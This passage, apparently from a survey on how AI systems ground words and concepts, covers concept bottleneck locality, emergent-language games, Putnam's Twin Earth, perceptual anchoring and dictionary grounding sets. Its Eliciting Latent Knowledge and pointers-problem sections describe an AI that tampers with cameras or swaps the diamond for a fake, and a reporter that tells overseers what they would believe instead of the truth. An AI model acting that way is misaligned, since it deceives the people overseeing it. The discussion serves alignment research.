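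In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by changing the images. A model respects *locality* if its prediction of each concept depends only on the image region that determines that concept. Unlike leakage, which concerns what information a score contains, locality concerns where that information comes from.

Raman and colleagues took photographs of birds and blacked out either the body part that a concept describes or an unrelated part. Hiding the relevant part changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model predicted the colour of a tail equally well after the tail was hidden. Raman and colleagues explain that it infers the colour from the head or body. This works for most birds, but such a model might not notice a bird with an unusual tail.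 The difference was larger on photographs of everyday scenes, where hiding the relevant part changed the score by 0.144 and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.095.

The problem can also occur without correlations between body parts. Raman and colleagues made images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the shape on the left did not help predict the shape on the right. Their networks identified every shape correctly, but a program that searched for the most disruptive change to the pixels elsewhere in the image could shift the scores of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of shallower networks shifted less, but still by at least 0.4.

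This is a very severe test because such changes would hardly ever occur by chance. Simply blacking out a shape gave much more sensible results with the same kind of seven-layer network. Its scores changed by 0.500 for the hidden shape and by only 0.052 for the others.

Training on images with more combinations of concepts made a concept's score vary less between images where that concept had the same value. Newer kinds of bottleneck were less sensitive to the worst-case changes, but on the bird images they still reacted almost equally to masks over relevant and irrelevant regions. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) is designed to derive each concept from the regions most relevant to it.

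### Two agents that understand each other's noise

In all of these systems, people chose the concepts and their names. When agents invent their own words, there is no intended meaning for them to get wrong, but the words may still not stand for anything a person would recognise. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied whether they do, using a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had designed a year earlier.

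Two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, see the same two photographs of different kinds of things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only the sender knows which one is the target, and it sends one of 100 initially meaningless symbols. The receiver sees the photographs in random order, and both networks get a reward if it picks the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of things, so the sender might signal "beaver" while looking at a different beaver from the one the receiver sees. Lazaridou and colleagues had hoped that this version would lead the symbols to stand for general concepts.

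The photographs covered 463 categories. For each photograph, the agents received 4,096 numbers from VGG, a network already trained to recognise objects, rather than the pixels. These numbers reflect what kind of thing an image shows, so the agents could have succeeded just by preserving the similarities in their input.

To see whether they did, Bouchacourt and Baroni computed how similar every pair of images was in VGG's numbers, the sender's internal numbers and the receiver's. They then correlated these lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 means two systems rank all the image pairs in the same order. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each game and counted a pair as successful if it won at least 80% of its rounds.

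| Game | Successful pairs of agents | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 96 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Different photographs | 19 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The successful agents matched each other almost perfectly but matched their input only weakly. In the game with the same photographs, the four pairs that failed stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Learning to communicate seems to have moved the agents away from what VGG had learned about objects.

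With this drift, images of the same category became less alike to the agents. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the drift, which is that the agents stopped distinguishing between dogs because they never have to tell one from another. That should have made images of the same category more alike.

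Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the images with random numbers, which depict nothing at all. These are the success rates of the best pair of agents from each game, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents communicated almost as well about noise as about photographs. In more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. This suggests that a symbol compares the two items, for example by marking which has the higher value on some mixture of the input numbers, rather than naming a kind of thing. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents rely on obscure low-level properties and have extracted no information about concepts.

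The evidence supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The noise replaced VGG's numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents could communicate about random pixels. Success with noise also shows only that the agents can communicate without concepts. When the two agents saw different photographs, their scores of 72% and 83% were well above chance, which they could reach only by using something that photographs of the same category have in common. VGG's numbers may have already contained this common information, without the agents forming any concept of their own.

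### Games that push words towards concepts

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) find the result unsurprising. If both agents see exactly the same image, the sender can transmit a kind of fingerprint of it, perhaps computed from individual pixels, without needing to recognise an object. They changed the game to make such fingerprints less effective. Their receiver has to pick the target from 128 images, and the sender can use a message of several symbols.

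In one experiment, researchers cropped, rotated and recoloured the image separately for each agent. The agents learned to see from scratch, with no information about the objects in the images, yet their messages carried roughly as much information about the objects as those of agents with a pretrained vision network. Rotating the sender's image made the messages more meaningful, while adding noise mostly made the game a little harder. A second task, in which the agents also had to work out how far the sender's image had been rotated, had a similar benefit without the elaborate changes to the images.

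However, a harder game does not always lead to recognisable concepts. *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning* (Keresztury and Bruni, 2020) used images of up to five scattered letters and other characters. The receiver never saw the sender's image, but had to pick out a version with the same spatial relations between the characters from among three images. The other two were very similar, but at least one relation was different. A person would probably name the characters and say where they were.

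The agents chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But when Keresztury and Bruni trained a classifier to identify the characters from the messages, it failed. The agents were apparently communicating about something else in the images, even though the game was designed to make that difficult.

In 2026, Toquebiau and colleagues' agents invented words for celebrities' faces. These words are easier to recognise, but each covers a group of human attributes rather than one.

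## Does such a word refer to the world or only to the sensor reading?

An agent's entry for a word may describe the sensor readings an object produces rather than what the object is, even if the agent has learned no shortcut and the entry gives the right answer for every object it has observed.

For example, the table-top robot might learn "gold" from a tray of gold and silver rings. Its entry for the word lists typical values for red, green and blue light and for shine, and the robot labels every ring on the tray correctly. Then someone adds a brass ring the same colour as the gold ones. Its readings all fit the entry, so the robot calls it gold, which is wrong even though the robot has applied the entry correctly.

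A density sensor would let the robot reject the brass ring, because gold weighs about 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and brass less than half as much. But tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold, so a gold-plated piece of tungsten would pass both tests. Each new channel reduces the number of things the robot mistakes for gold, but the entry still consists of readings that gold usually produces.

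This question arises even for "red". A white mug under a red lamp can give the same camera readings as a red mug under a white lamp, but people would still call the first mug white.

### Putnam's argument

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends on the world as well as on the criteria in the speaker's head. Philosophers had generally assumed that knowing a word's meaning consists of being in a certain mental state, and that a word's meaning (its intension) determines which things it refers to (its extension). If both are true, two people in the same mental state must use a word to refer to the same things.

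Putnam's counterexample is an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. This liquid looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water", even though one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

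In Putnam's explanation, people often introduce such words by pointing at samples. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that the word covers anything that is the same liquid as most of what people nearby call water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the example. Scientists may take a long time to discover what makes two samples the same liquid.

Putnam also imagined a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold but that a modern chemist could. Putnam thought Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, because the Greek word already referred to whatever had the same hidden structure as ordinary gold. The rival view is that the word covered anything that passed the tests available at the time, so Archimedes would have been right.

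Putnam replied that the metal would have behaved differently from gold in other experiments, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted. If Archimedes had seen this, he would have concluded that the metal might not be gold. The rival view also makes it hard to explain how scientists who use different tests can discuss the same substance. Putnam's reply depends on what speakers intend, though, and he admitted that nobody can be certain what speakers of ancient Greek intended.

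Suppose one robot learns "gold" from gold rings and an identical robot learns it from rings made of a perfect imitation. They end up with identical numerical entries for the word. If Putnam's argument applies to robots, their words refer to different metals, and an auditor can't tell from the entries alone which metal each robot's word refers to.

But the argument probably does not apply to such simple robots. Archimedes could have reconsidered whether the metal was gold after seeing it melt. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still use "elm" to refer to elms because other people knew the difference. A robot that only compares readings with typical values can neither reconsider nor ask an expert, so its word seems to mean "looks like gold". This is a fault only if the word is meant to refer to gold itself, as it must for buying jewellery but not for sorting beads by colour.

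Roy (2005), in *Semiotic Schemas*, sets a stricter condition for beliefs about particular objects. An agent's belief that a cup is on the table is grounded only if that cup caused the belief and the belief predicts what would happen if the agent acted on the cup. If a robot mistakes a poster of a cup for a real one, its belief is not grounded.

### The diamond in the vault

The difference between a thing and its appearance matters more when a word states a goal. A robot that only sorts rings will occasionally come across an imitation by chance, but one whose goal is to have a gold ring on the table chooses actions that produce the right readings. Those actions could include holding a photograph of a gold ring in front of the camera.

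*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more elaborate case, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, and another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video could show a diamond on its pedestal in every case.

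"The diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are therefore either both true or both false until something makes the camera's image misleading. But the predictor must represent the difference internally. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it has to account for someone tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. To extract it, they consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

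People could train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer. In these cases, a weak AI would run the vault, and any tampering would be clumsy enough for people to notice. This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* turns what the predictor has worked out into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

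| Situation | Used in training | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Visible theft | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | No | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get every training question right. If people mislabel even one video, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake. Concept labels can expose a reasoning shortcut, but here the same video can fool the people who supply the labels.

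### Why more examples do not separate the two meanings

More videos of the same kind would not separate the two reporters. People can only label a video reliably if they can tell what happened, and in those cases the human simulator also gives the right answer. Separating the reporters requires correct labels for videos that would fool a viewer. Christiano and colleagues examine three ways to get such labels, and they reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one.

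One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and a viewer who considers only three others notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this viewer gives the wrong answer. One that imitates an ideal viewer, who checks all one hundred, gives the right answer but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

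AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a model that can explain something may cost far more than training one that can predict it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. A future version might be much cheaper to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. People might then be unable to catch up with the predictor at a reasonable cost.

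People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best, but that model might not include diamonds. A person's own model has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". If the predictor records what is at each point in space, people can easily translate between the models by looking up which points contain the diamond. But if the best model consists of unfamiliar parts, people may not know which parts correspond to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*.

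These arguments show only that the methods might produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a more general result. They distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches the agent's own best guess. An answer *y* to a question about a quantity *Y* is honest if

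P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | observations) for every other answer *y*′

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world.

In one example, an agent answers questions about the weather using reports from a weather station. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the agent's word "wind" refers to the gauge reading, the agent will keep reporting calm weather. If the word refers to the actual wind, the agent will rely on the other measurements and on how windy it usually is. Developers can train for the second meaning if another station measures the wind. They can't do this for sunshine if no instrument measures it, because they have nothing to check the agent's answers against.

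Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator who grades the answers makes mistakes that an agent can learn, every agent that does as well as possible in all conditions will imitate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the training method may still produce an imitator if the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation and the method doesn't favor any of the equally capable agents.

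This result does not show how often such training would go wrong. It also applies only to methods that judge agents by their behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal states. Friedl and colleagues cite work on predicting a language model's beliefs from its internal states and on test sets for detecting tampered measurements, but propose no solution of their own.

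### Goals about things people cannot observe

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that stating goals only in terms of what people can observe would leave out most of what they want. Suppose an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, and one world has a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person may rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves and the person ranks those pictures low, the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

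Wentworth treats a person as an agent whose model of the world contains many variables. Some are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye. Most are hidden, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and the person has to infer them. What the person wants is a function *u* of the hidden variables, but the person can act only on an estimate:

estimate = E[*u*(hidden variables) | observations]

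Here E is the expected value. An AI can raise this estimate by changing what the person observes while the hidden variables stay the same or get worse. But people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. They also care about strangers they will never meet, and an AI can't learn this from their choices if those choices never affect the strangers.

Some hidden variables in a person's model of the world may not correspond to anything real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do. Trees are easier because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like, and other models of the world could also contain this pattern. An AI therefore has to find out which of a person's variables correspond to something real, and to what. The ontology mismatch that arises for reports also arises for goals, because an AI that uses the person's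 model may predict poorly, while one that uses its own may lack the variables the person cares about.

### Several independent sensors

Additional sensors can make an agent harder to fool. If a camera and a scale are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once only 0.01% of the time. An auditor can also look for disagreements between sensors, such as when the camera shows a mug on the scale but the scale reads zero.

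This calculation fails if something affects both sensors at once. The vault's system searches for actions whose predicted results look good, so if people judge it by ten sensors, it may find actions that fool all ten. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. People might have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. A discussion of the vault problem, *some hacky elk ideas*, considers withholding some sensor data from the model. This would work best if fooling the withheld sensors took different work from fooling the others.

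Different types of sensor can also provide different information. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a system that combines data from two cameras and a radio-tag reader in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*. A tag can identify one parcel among several that look alike, although someone could move the tag to another parcel.

### Keeping a name attached to one object

Robots also need to keep track of objects they can't currently see. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) define *anchoring* as creating and maintaining the link between the symbol for a physical object and the sensor data from that object. Anchoring concerns names for individual things, such as "cup-22", rather than general words such as "blue".

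The link is stored in a human-readable record called an *anchor*. In Coradeschi and Loutfi's examples, a robot patrolled corridors with a camera and an electronic nose. The anchor "Gar-36" describes a green garbage can that smells of ethanol, and gives its position and a "life" value of 0.8. A similar-looking can has its own anchor, "Gar-34", which doesn't yet include a smell. An anchor's life value falls when the robot doesn't see the can where it expects to, and the robot deletes the anchor when the value reaches zero. An auditor can therefore see which objects the robot is tracking and which it has recently failed to find.

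Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Relational Object Tracking*, built a system that decides whether an object in view is new or already has an anchor. It compares the object with existing anchors by category, colour, size, position and time since the last sighting, and gives each comparison a score between 0 and 1. For position, the formula is

similarity = exp(−distance between the two positions)

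People labelled 5,400 sets of these scores as matches or non-matches. A classifier trained on 3,780 of them correctly classified 96.4% of the remaining 1,620. This result is for matching objects the system can see and doesn't measure how well it tracks hidden ones.

A separate program tracks the possible positions of hidden objects, using relations between objects that the researchers had specified in advance. In one demonstration, a hand covered an apple and moved it. Without this program, the system lost "apple-1" and called the apple "apple-3" when it reappeared. With the program, it recognised the apple as "apple-1". It also tracked a small block under one of three identical larger blocks while someone shuffled them. Persson and colleagues present these as demonstrations and give no success rates. *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) extended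 the approach to cases where a hidden object could be in any of several separate places.

The name "apple-1" can thus refer to an apple that no sensor currently detects. But the system still relies on appearance and position to decide which object gets the name. In another demonstration, a hand holding a hidden ball covered a second, visible ball and then revealed the first. The system treated the revealed ball as new because it looked different. If the balls had been identical, it might have given the revealed ball the covered ball's name. If someone replaced the red mug with an identical mug in the same place, the scores for colour, size and position would all be 1. Anchoring therefore could not detect that a diamond had been replaced with a perfect fake.

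### Models that infer hidden causes

The system could track the apple because it represented the apple's position with a variable separate from the camera image. More generally, a model can specify how hidden causes produce sensor readings, then infer the likely causes from the readings.

In this invented example, the table-top robot starts with a 90% probability that there is a mug on the table. If there is a mug, the camera always shows it, and the scale wrongly reads zero 1 time in 1,000. If there is no mug, the scale always reads zero, and the camera shows a mug only if someone has put a photograph in front of it, which happens 1 time in 100. To find the probability of a mug, the robot divides the probability weight for "mug" by the sum of the weights for "mug" and "no mug".

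| Readings | Weight for "mug" | Weight for "no mug" | Probability of a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shows a mug | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Camera shows a mug, scale reads zero | 0.9 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 | 47% |

This model can represent a missing mug that still appears on camera, which a classifier that maps the image directly to the word "mug" cannot. An auditor can therefore see what the robot infers about the mug separately from what the camera shows, and check which readings would change the conclusion. However, the model covers only the explanations its designers included. If they had left out the photograph, the weight for "no mug" would be zero, and the robot would remain certain that there was a mug even when the scale read zero.

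The hidden variables that a neural network learns are unlabeled. The vault's predictor may already have internal states that distinguish a real diamond from an image of one, but an auditor would still have to find them and check that the reporter's answers depend on them. Friedl and colleagues set aside ontology mismatch by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables to describe the world.

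## Can abstract words be built from words grounded in the senses?

A sensor in the right place would detect a hidden apple or a stolen diamond, but many words don't refer to anything a sensor could detect. A camera can't show who owns a mug, or whether somebody promised to wash it. Words like "own" and "promise" might still connect to the senses indirectly, through other words, as Harnad's "zebra" does. They might also get their meaning from what an agent can do with things, or from the rules by which people deal with one another.

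### From "red" to "promise"

Some words require much more than the readings from one object:

| Word | What the table-top robot needs in order to apply it |
|---|---|
| Red | Readings from one object |
| Left of | Positions of two objects, and a point of view |
| Heavy | The result of lifting the object |
| Container | What would happen if someone put things into it |
| Owner | What people did or agreed earlier, and the rules they follow |
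| Promise | What a speaker has committed to, and what would count as keeping to it |

To judge "left of", a robot needs two positions and has to know whose left is meant, because a person across the table has the opposite left. "Heavy" is harder, since a full can and an empty one may look exactly alike. The survey *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024) lists weight, hardness and deformability among the attributes that an agent can't fully learn by looking, and mentions that lifting an opaque container gives meaning to its emptiness. The robot has to lift the object, but lifting produces a force-sensor reading, so "heavy" can still have a feature channel.

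A bottle, a bag and a drawer look very different, but they are all containers because each would hold things that someone put into it. A bowl that nobody ever fills is a container too, so the word can't depend on what has happened to the object. The robot can still test whether the bowl is a container by dropping a ball into it and moving the bowl.

Sensory features are not enough to define "owner". Suppose Ana and Ben have identical mugs, and Ana sells hers to Ben by text message while both mugs stand on the table. The mug's owner changes, but a robot's sensor readings of it don't, and no test the robot could run on the mug would reveal the sale. The robot might see the message, which is good evidence of the sale, but the message counts as a sale only because people accept rules that make it one.

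"Promise" adds a further difficulty because "I'll bring the mug back tomorrow" can sound the same whether it is a promise, a guess or a line in a play. A promise also differs from a reliable forecast, because it is still a promise if the speaker breaks it by keeping the mug. An agent that took "promise" to mean "a statement about one's own actions that comes true" would not apply the word to broken promises, which is when people most need it.

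Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* that a word can be called abstract for two different reasons. "Shape" is abstract because it refers to a property of properties such as "round", even though anyone can see shapes. "Quark" is abstract in the other sense, since it refers to an object that nobody can perceive. If concrete means perceivable, words for emotions are fairly concrete, because people feel emotions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest teaching "glee" by pointing to people who look and act gleeful and to others who don't. A robot could learn from such examples too, though its word might then refer only to the look of glee.

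### When a word covers things that look different

An agent might try to learn "container" from labelled pictures of bottles, bags and drawers. Vera's *Lexical Consensus* experiments, from June 2026, suggest that this would be hard, because a few images per word were enough only when the fixed visual network already grouped the things the word covered. Accuracy fell gradually as words cut across the network's groupings, and was about 65% for words that combined two categories at a medium distance. When Vera replaced the network's numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 30%, roughly the level of guessing. Vera describes accuracy on the most scattered words as approaching chance, but the program still named more than half of their images correctly after five examples per word.

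Related meanings did not make up for visual differences between categories. Vera tested 100 pairs of categories and measured relatedness by the positions of their names in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Visual distance explained 24.5% of the variation in accuracy that remained after allowing for relatedness, while relatedness explained 0.2% of the variation that remained after allowing for visual distance. So a bag and a bottle would be no easier to learn as one word just because both are containers.

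The words were also less useful for finding things than for naming them. One learner stored the average of each word's examples and then had to choose an image for a word from ten candidates, including wrong ones that looked similar. It was right 47% of the time for natural categories and about 30% for the combined ones.

These results come from small photographs, very few examples and a network that could not change. An agent that adjusted its vision while learning might do better with "container", but it would not do better with "owner", because Ana's mug and Ben's mug produce the same image.

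### A few hundred words that define the rest

Definitions can group things that look nothing alike. Anyone who knows "glee", "another" and "misfortune" can learn the German word "Schadenfreude" from the phrase "glee at another's misfortune". Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues worked out the smallest number of words a person would need to know to learn all the others from definitions.

They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They then repeatedly deleted words that no remaining definition used, until there were none left to delete. The remaining words, which they call the *Kernel*, make up about a tenth of the dictionary and can be used to define all the others.

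The Kernel is still larger than necessary. A *grounding set* is any set of words from which a reader can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order. It has to include at least one word from every circle of definitions. Suppose a dictionary defines "own" by "belong" and "belong" by "own". A reader has to know one of these words already to learn the other from the dictionary. If the reader knows a word in every circle, there is always some unknown word whose definition contains only known ones, so the reader can learn that word, then the next.

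| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Finding the smallest set is a very hard computing problem. The sets for Cambridge and Longman are the smallest possible, and those for the two large dictionaries are close to the smallest after several days of computation. In all four dictionaries, about 1.5% of the words or slightly less are enough.

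This makes composition look much more feasible than the size of a vocabulary suggests. Schlangen and colleagues' program had classifiers for 429 to 682 words, depending on the collection of photographs, and only 373 words are needed to define the rest of the Cambridge dictionary. Every dictionary also has a huge number of these smallest defining sets, so a designer could look for one whose words are easy to learn from sensors.

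However, the designer's choice is limited. Most of the Kernel is a large cluster called the *Core*, in which a chain of definitions leads from every word to every other. The rest is small clusters around it. In the smallest grounding sets that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found, between 51% and 84% of the words were from the Core. People learn Core words early and use them often, but these words are on average less concrete than those in the surrounding clusters, and about as concrete as the words outside the Kernel. A grounding set therefore contains more than concrete words like "red" and "mug". If a circle of definitions contains only abstract words, such as "own" and "belong", every grounding set must include at least one of them, and the agent has to learn that word in some other way.

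The analysis also simplifies definitions by using only the first meaning of each word and ignoring word order and grammatical words such as "if" and "is". The definitions of "lender" and "borrower" might both contain "person", "give", "thing" and "return", and only the grammar would show who gives what to whom. An agent would need to handle this grammar before it could use any definition.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim only that a grounding set is enough in principle. They say people almost certainly don't learn one such set from experience first and then everything else from definitions. They expect people to keep combining definitions with direct experience throughout their lives.

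### How errors build up

One reason to keep returning to experience is that a definition passes on the errors of its parts. Suppose an agent defines a word by ten others, applies each of these correctly 95% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The probability that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each of the ten words depends on ten others that are each right 95% of the time, the probability that all hundred are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a ten-word definition to be right 95% of the time, each word would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Chains of definitions can also be long, and some words in the Merriam-Webster dictionary are 14 steps away from the Kernel.

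The estimate assumes that the errors are independent. The definition would be right 95% of the time if all ten words failed in the same situations, such as in poor light, but only 50% of the time if no two ever failed together. The agent may also reach the right answer when it gets one of the words wrong. For example, a robot that mistakes a cup's colour can still recognise it as a container. Feedback on the finished word can also correct errors without anyone tracing them to their source.

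Composition is easier to audit than the alternatives. An auditor can test each defining word separately and then test the phrase, as Quigley and Maynard did with RED WEST, to find out whether the problem lies in one of the words or in their combination. The work grows with the number of words, but each check is of a familiar kind.

### Carnap's construction and Quine's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to construct all knowledge in this way in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928). He started from a person's total experiences at single moments and one relation between them, remembered similarity. He used only logic to define qualities such as colours from these. He then sketched how to define physical objects, then other people's minds, and finally cultural objects such as customs and states. "Owner" and "promise" would belong with the cultural objects.

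Words for what a thing would do, such as "soluble", were hard to define early on. Suppose "soluble" means "if it is in water, it dissolves". In the logic Carnap used, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so a match that burned up without ever touching water would count as soluble. In 1936, Carnap replaced such definitions with conditional rules, such as "if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves". This rule doesn't cover things that nobody has tested, so it defines the word only partially. "Container" needs the same kind of rule, because it also describes what a thing would do, and some bowls are never filled.

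W. V. O. Quine made a more general objection in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Carnap had proposed getting from experiences to objects by assigning colours and other qualities to points in space and time in the most orderly way overall. Quine pointed out that this gives no way to translate the statement that a quality "is at" a certain point into statements about experience. He thought the failure was unavoidable because we can test statements about the world against experience "only as a corporate body", not one by one.

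For example, the table-top robot may believe that a can is heavy, then lift it and get a low reading from its force sensor. The robot may have been wrong about the can, the sensor may be faulty, or someone may have just emptied the can. The reading conflicts with the robot's beliefs taken together, but doesn't determine which one to give up.

Quine's objection applies to the connection between a grounding set and the senses. It doesn't refute the dictionary studies, which concern how words define other words. If Quine is right, even "heavy" has no fixed list of sensor readings that would settle whether it applies, and an auditor who reads its entry also has to know what else the agent assumes. For "red", that may be one assumption about the colour of the lamp, but for "owner" it could include most of what the agent believes about people.

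### Words as predictions about actions

Carnap's rule for "soluble" pairs an action with a result, and robots can learn words in this form, such as "ball" for a thing that rolls when pushed. The roboticist Emre Ugur and colleagues have used this idea to have robots group objects by the effects of the robots' own actions. A can lying on its side also rolls, but not when pushed from the end, so the robot has to push an object from more than one direction to tell a can from a ball. It can then learn which visible features go with rolling and recognise a ball before touching it.

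*Learning Sensorimotor Concepts Without Reinforcement* (Mohammad and Nishida, 2013) reviews such approaches. In one, a concept represents an object by its *affordances*, the actions it makes possible, rather than by how it looks. Another describes an agent's whole situation by *tests*, predictions of what the agent would observe if it carried out a certain series of actions. Horde, a system described by Richard Sutton and colleagues in 2011, similarly treats an item of knowledge as a question about future sensor readings under a given way of behaving, together with a learned answer. For the table-top robot, "this can is heavy" might become "if I lift this can, the force sensor will read more than 10 newtons".

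Mohammad and Nishida's own program looks for patterns that recur in a robot's sensor readings and motor commands taken together. A small simulated robot drives among cylinders and cubes, and its only goal is to avoid collisions. Driving around a cylinder produces a different pattern from driving around a cube, and the program stores an average of each. To identify a new object, the robot activates the stored patterns in turn and compares each one with what it senses. The program discards patterns that involve only the sensors, because they don't depend on anything the robot does.

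George Konidaris and colleagues derive symbols from a robot's skills. One symbol stands for the situations in which the robot can use a skill, and another for the situations the skill leads to. Jetchev, Lang and Toussaint, in *Learning Grounded Relational Symbols from Continuous Data for Abstract Reasoning*, instead had a program search for the symbols that best predict the results of a robot's actions. Their simulated robot worked with seven cubes on a table. It could grasp an object or open its hand over another, and it earned more reward the higher it stacked the cubes.

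Each symbol is a region in the space of measurements, with a centre and a width for each measurement:

activation = exp(−sum of ((reading − centre) ÷ width)²)

The symbol applies if the activation is above 0.5. Suppose a symbol for pairs of blocks has a centre of 6 cm and a width of 3 cm for the difference in height, and a centre of 0 cm and a width of 4 cm for the sideways distance (these numbers are invented). A block that is 7 cm higher than another and 1 cm to the side gives an activation of 0.84, so the symbol applies. A block that is directly above another but 12 cm higher gives 0.02, so the symbol doesn't apply. The symbol therefore means roughly "directly on top of".

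The program chose the centres and widths by three criteria: the robot's actions had to change which symbols applied in a predictable way, the symbols had to predict the reward, and the regions had to be small. Keeping the regions small also removed symbols that the robot didn't need. In almost every run, the program learned a symbol that meant "in the robot's hand". It also learned one for pairs of blocks, which meant "directly on top of" in one run and "anywhere above in the same stack" in another. It never learned "next to", which would have been just as easy to represent but doesn't help to build towers. In a bowling game, the program learned a symbol for two pins in line with the ball's path, since a ball thrown at one will probably knock over the other. On a real robot arm, 30 random actions were enough to learn symbols for stacking cans.

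These symbols are relational and partly about use, but they are still easy to audit. An auditor can read the centres and widths, or have the robot perform an action and compare the result with the prediction. The symbols do still need auditing. When Jetchev and colleagues added balls to the table, the program learned to tell them from cubes by size, because all the balls differed in size from the cubes. It would have failed to distinguish a ball from a cube of the same size. With measurements from a depth camera, which records how far away each visible point is, the program could learn a symbol for a round shape.

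Predictions also capture part of what people mean by "owner". A robot could learn that Ana objects when it takes her mug. But Ana may not object if she is asleep or generous, and a thief may object when the robot takes a mug he stole from Ben. People's reactions are therefore fallible evidence of who owns something. "Promise" is harder to ground in predictions of what a speaker will do, because a promise concerns what the speaker ought to do.

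### Words learned from language and social practice

People learn who owns a mug mostly from what others tell them, and they learn what ownership involves from living among people who own things. An agent could represent the word "own" by a record of who bought or received what, together with rules that the owner may use, lend or sell the thing and that others should ask first. An auditor can test this representation by checking the conclusions the agent draws. For example, if Ben buys Ana's mug and leaves it in her kitchen, an agent that applies the rules will ask Ben before using it, while one that goes by location will ask Ana.

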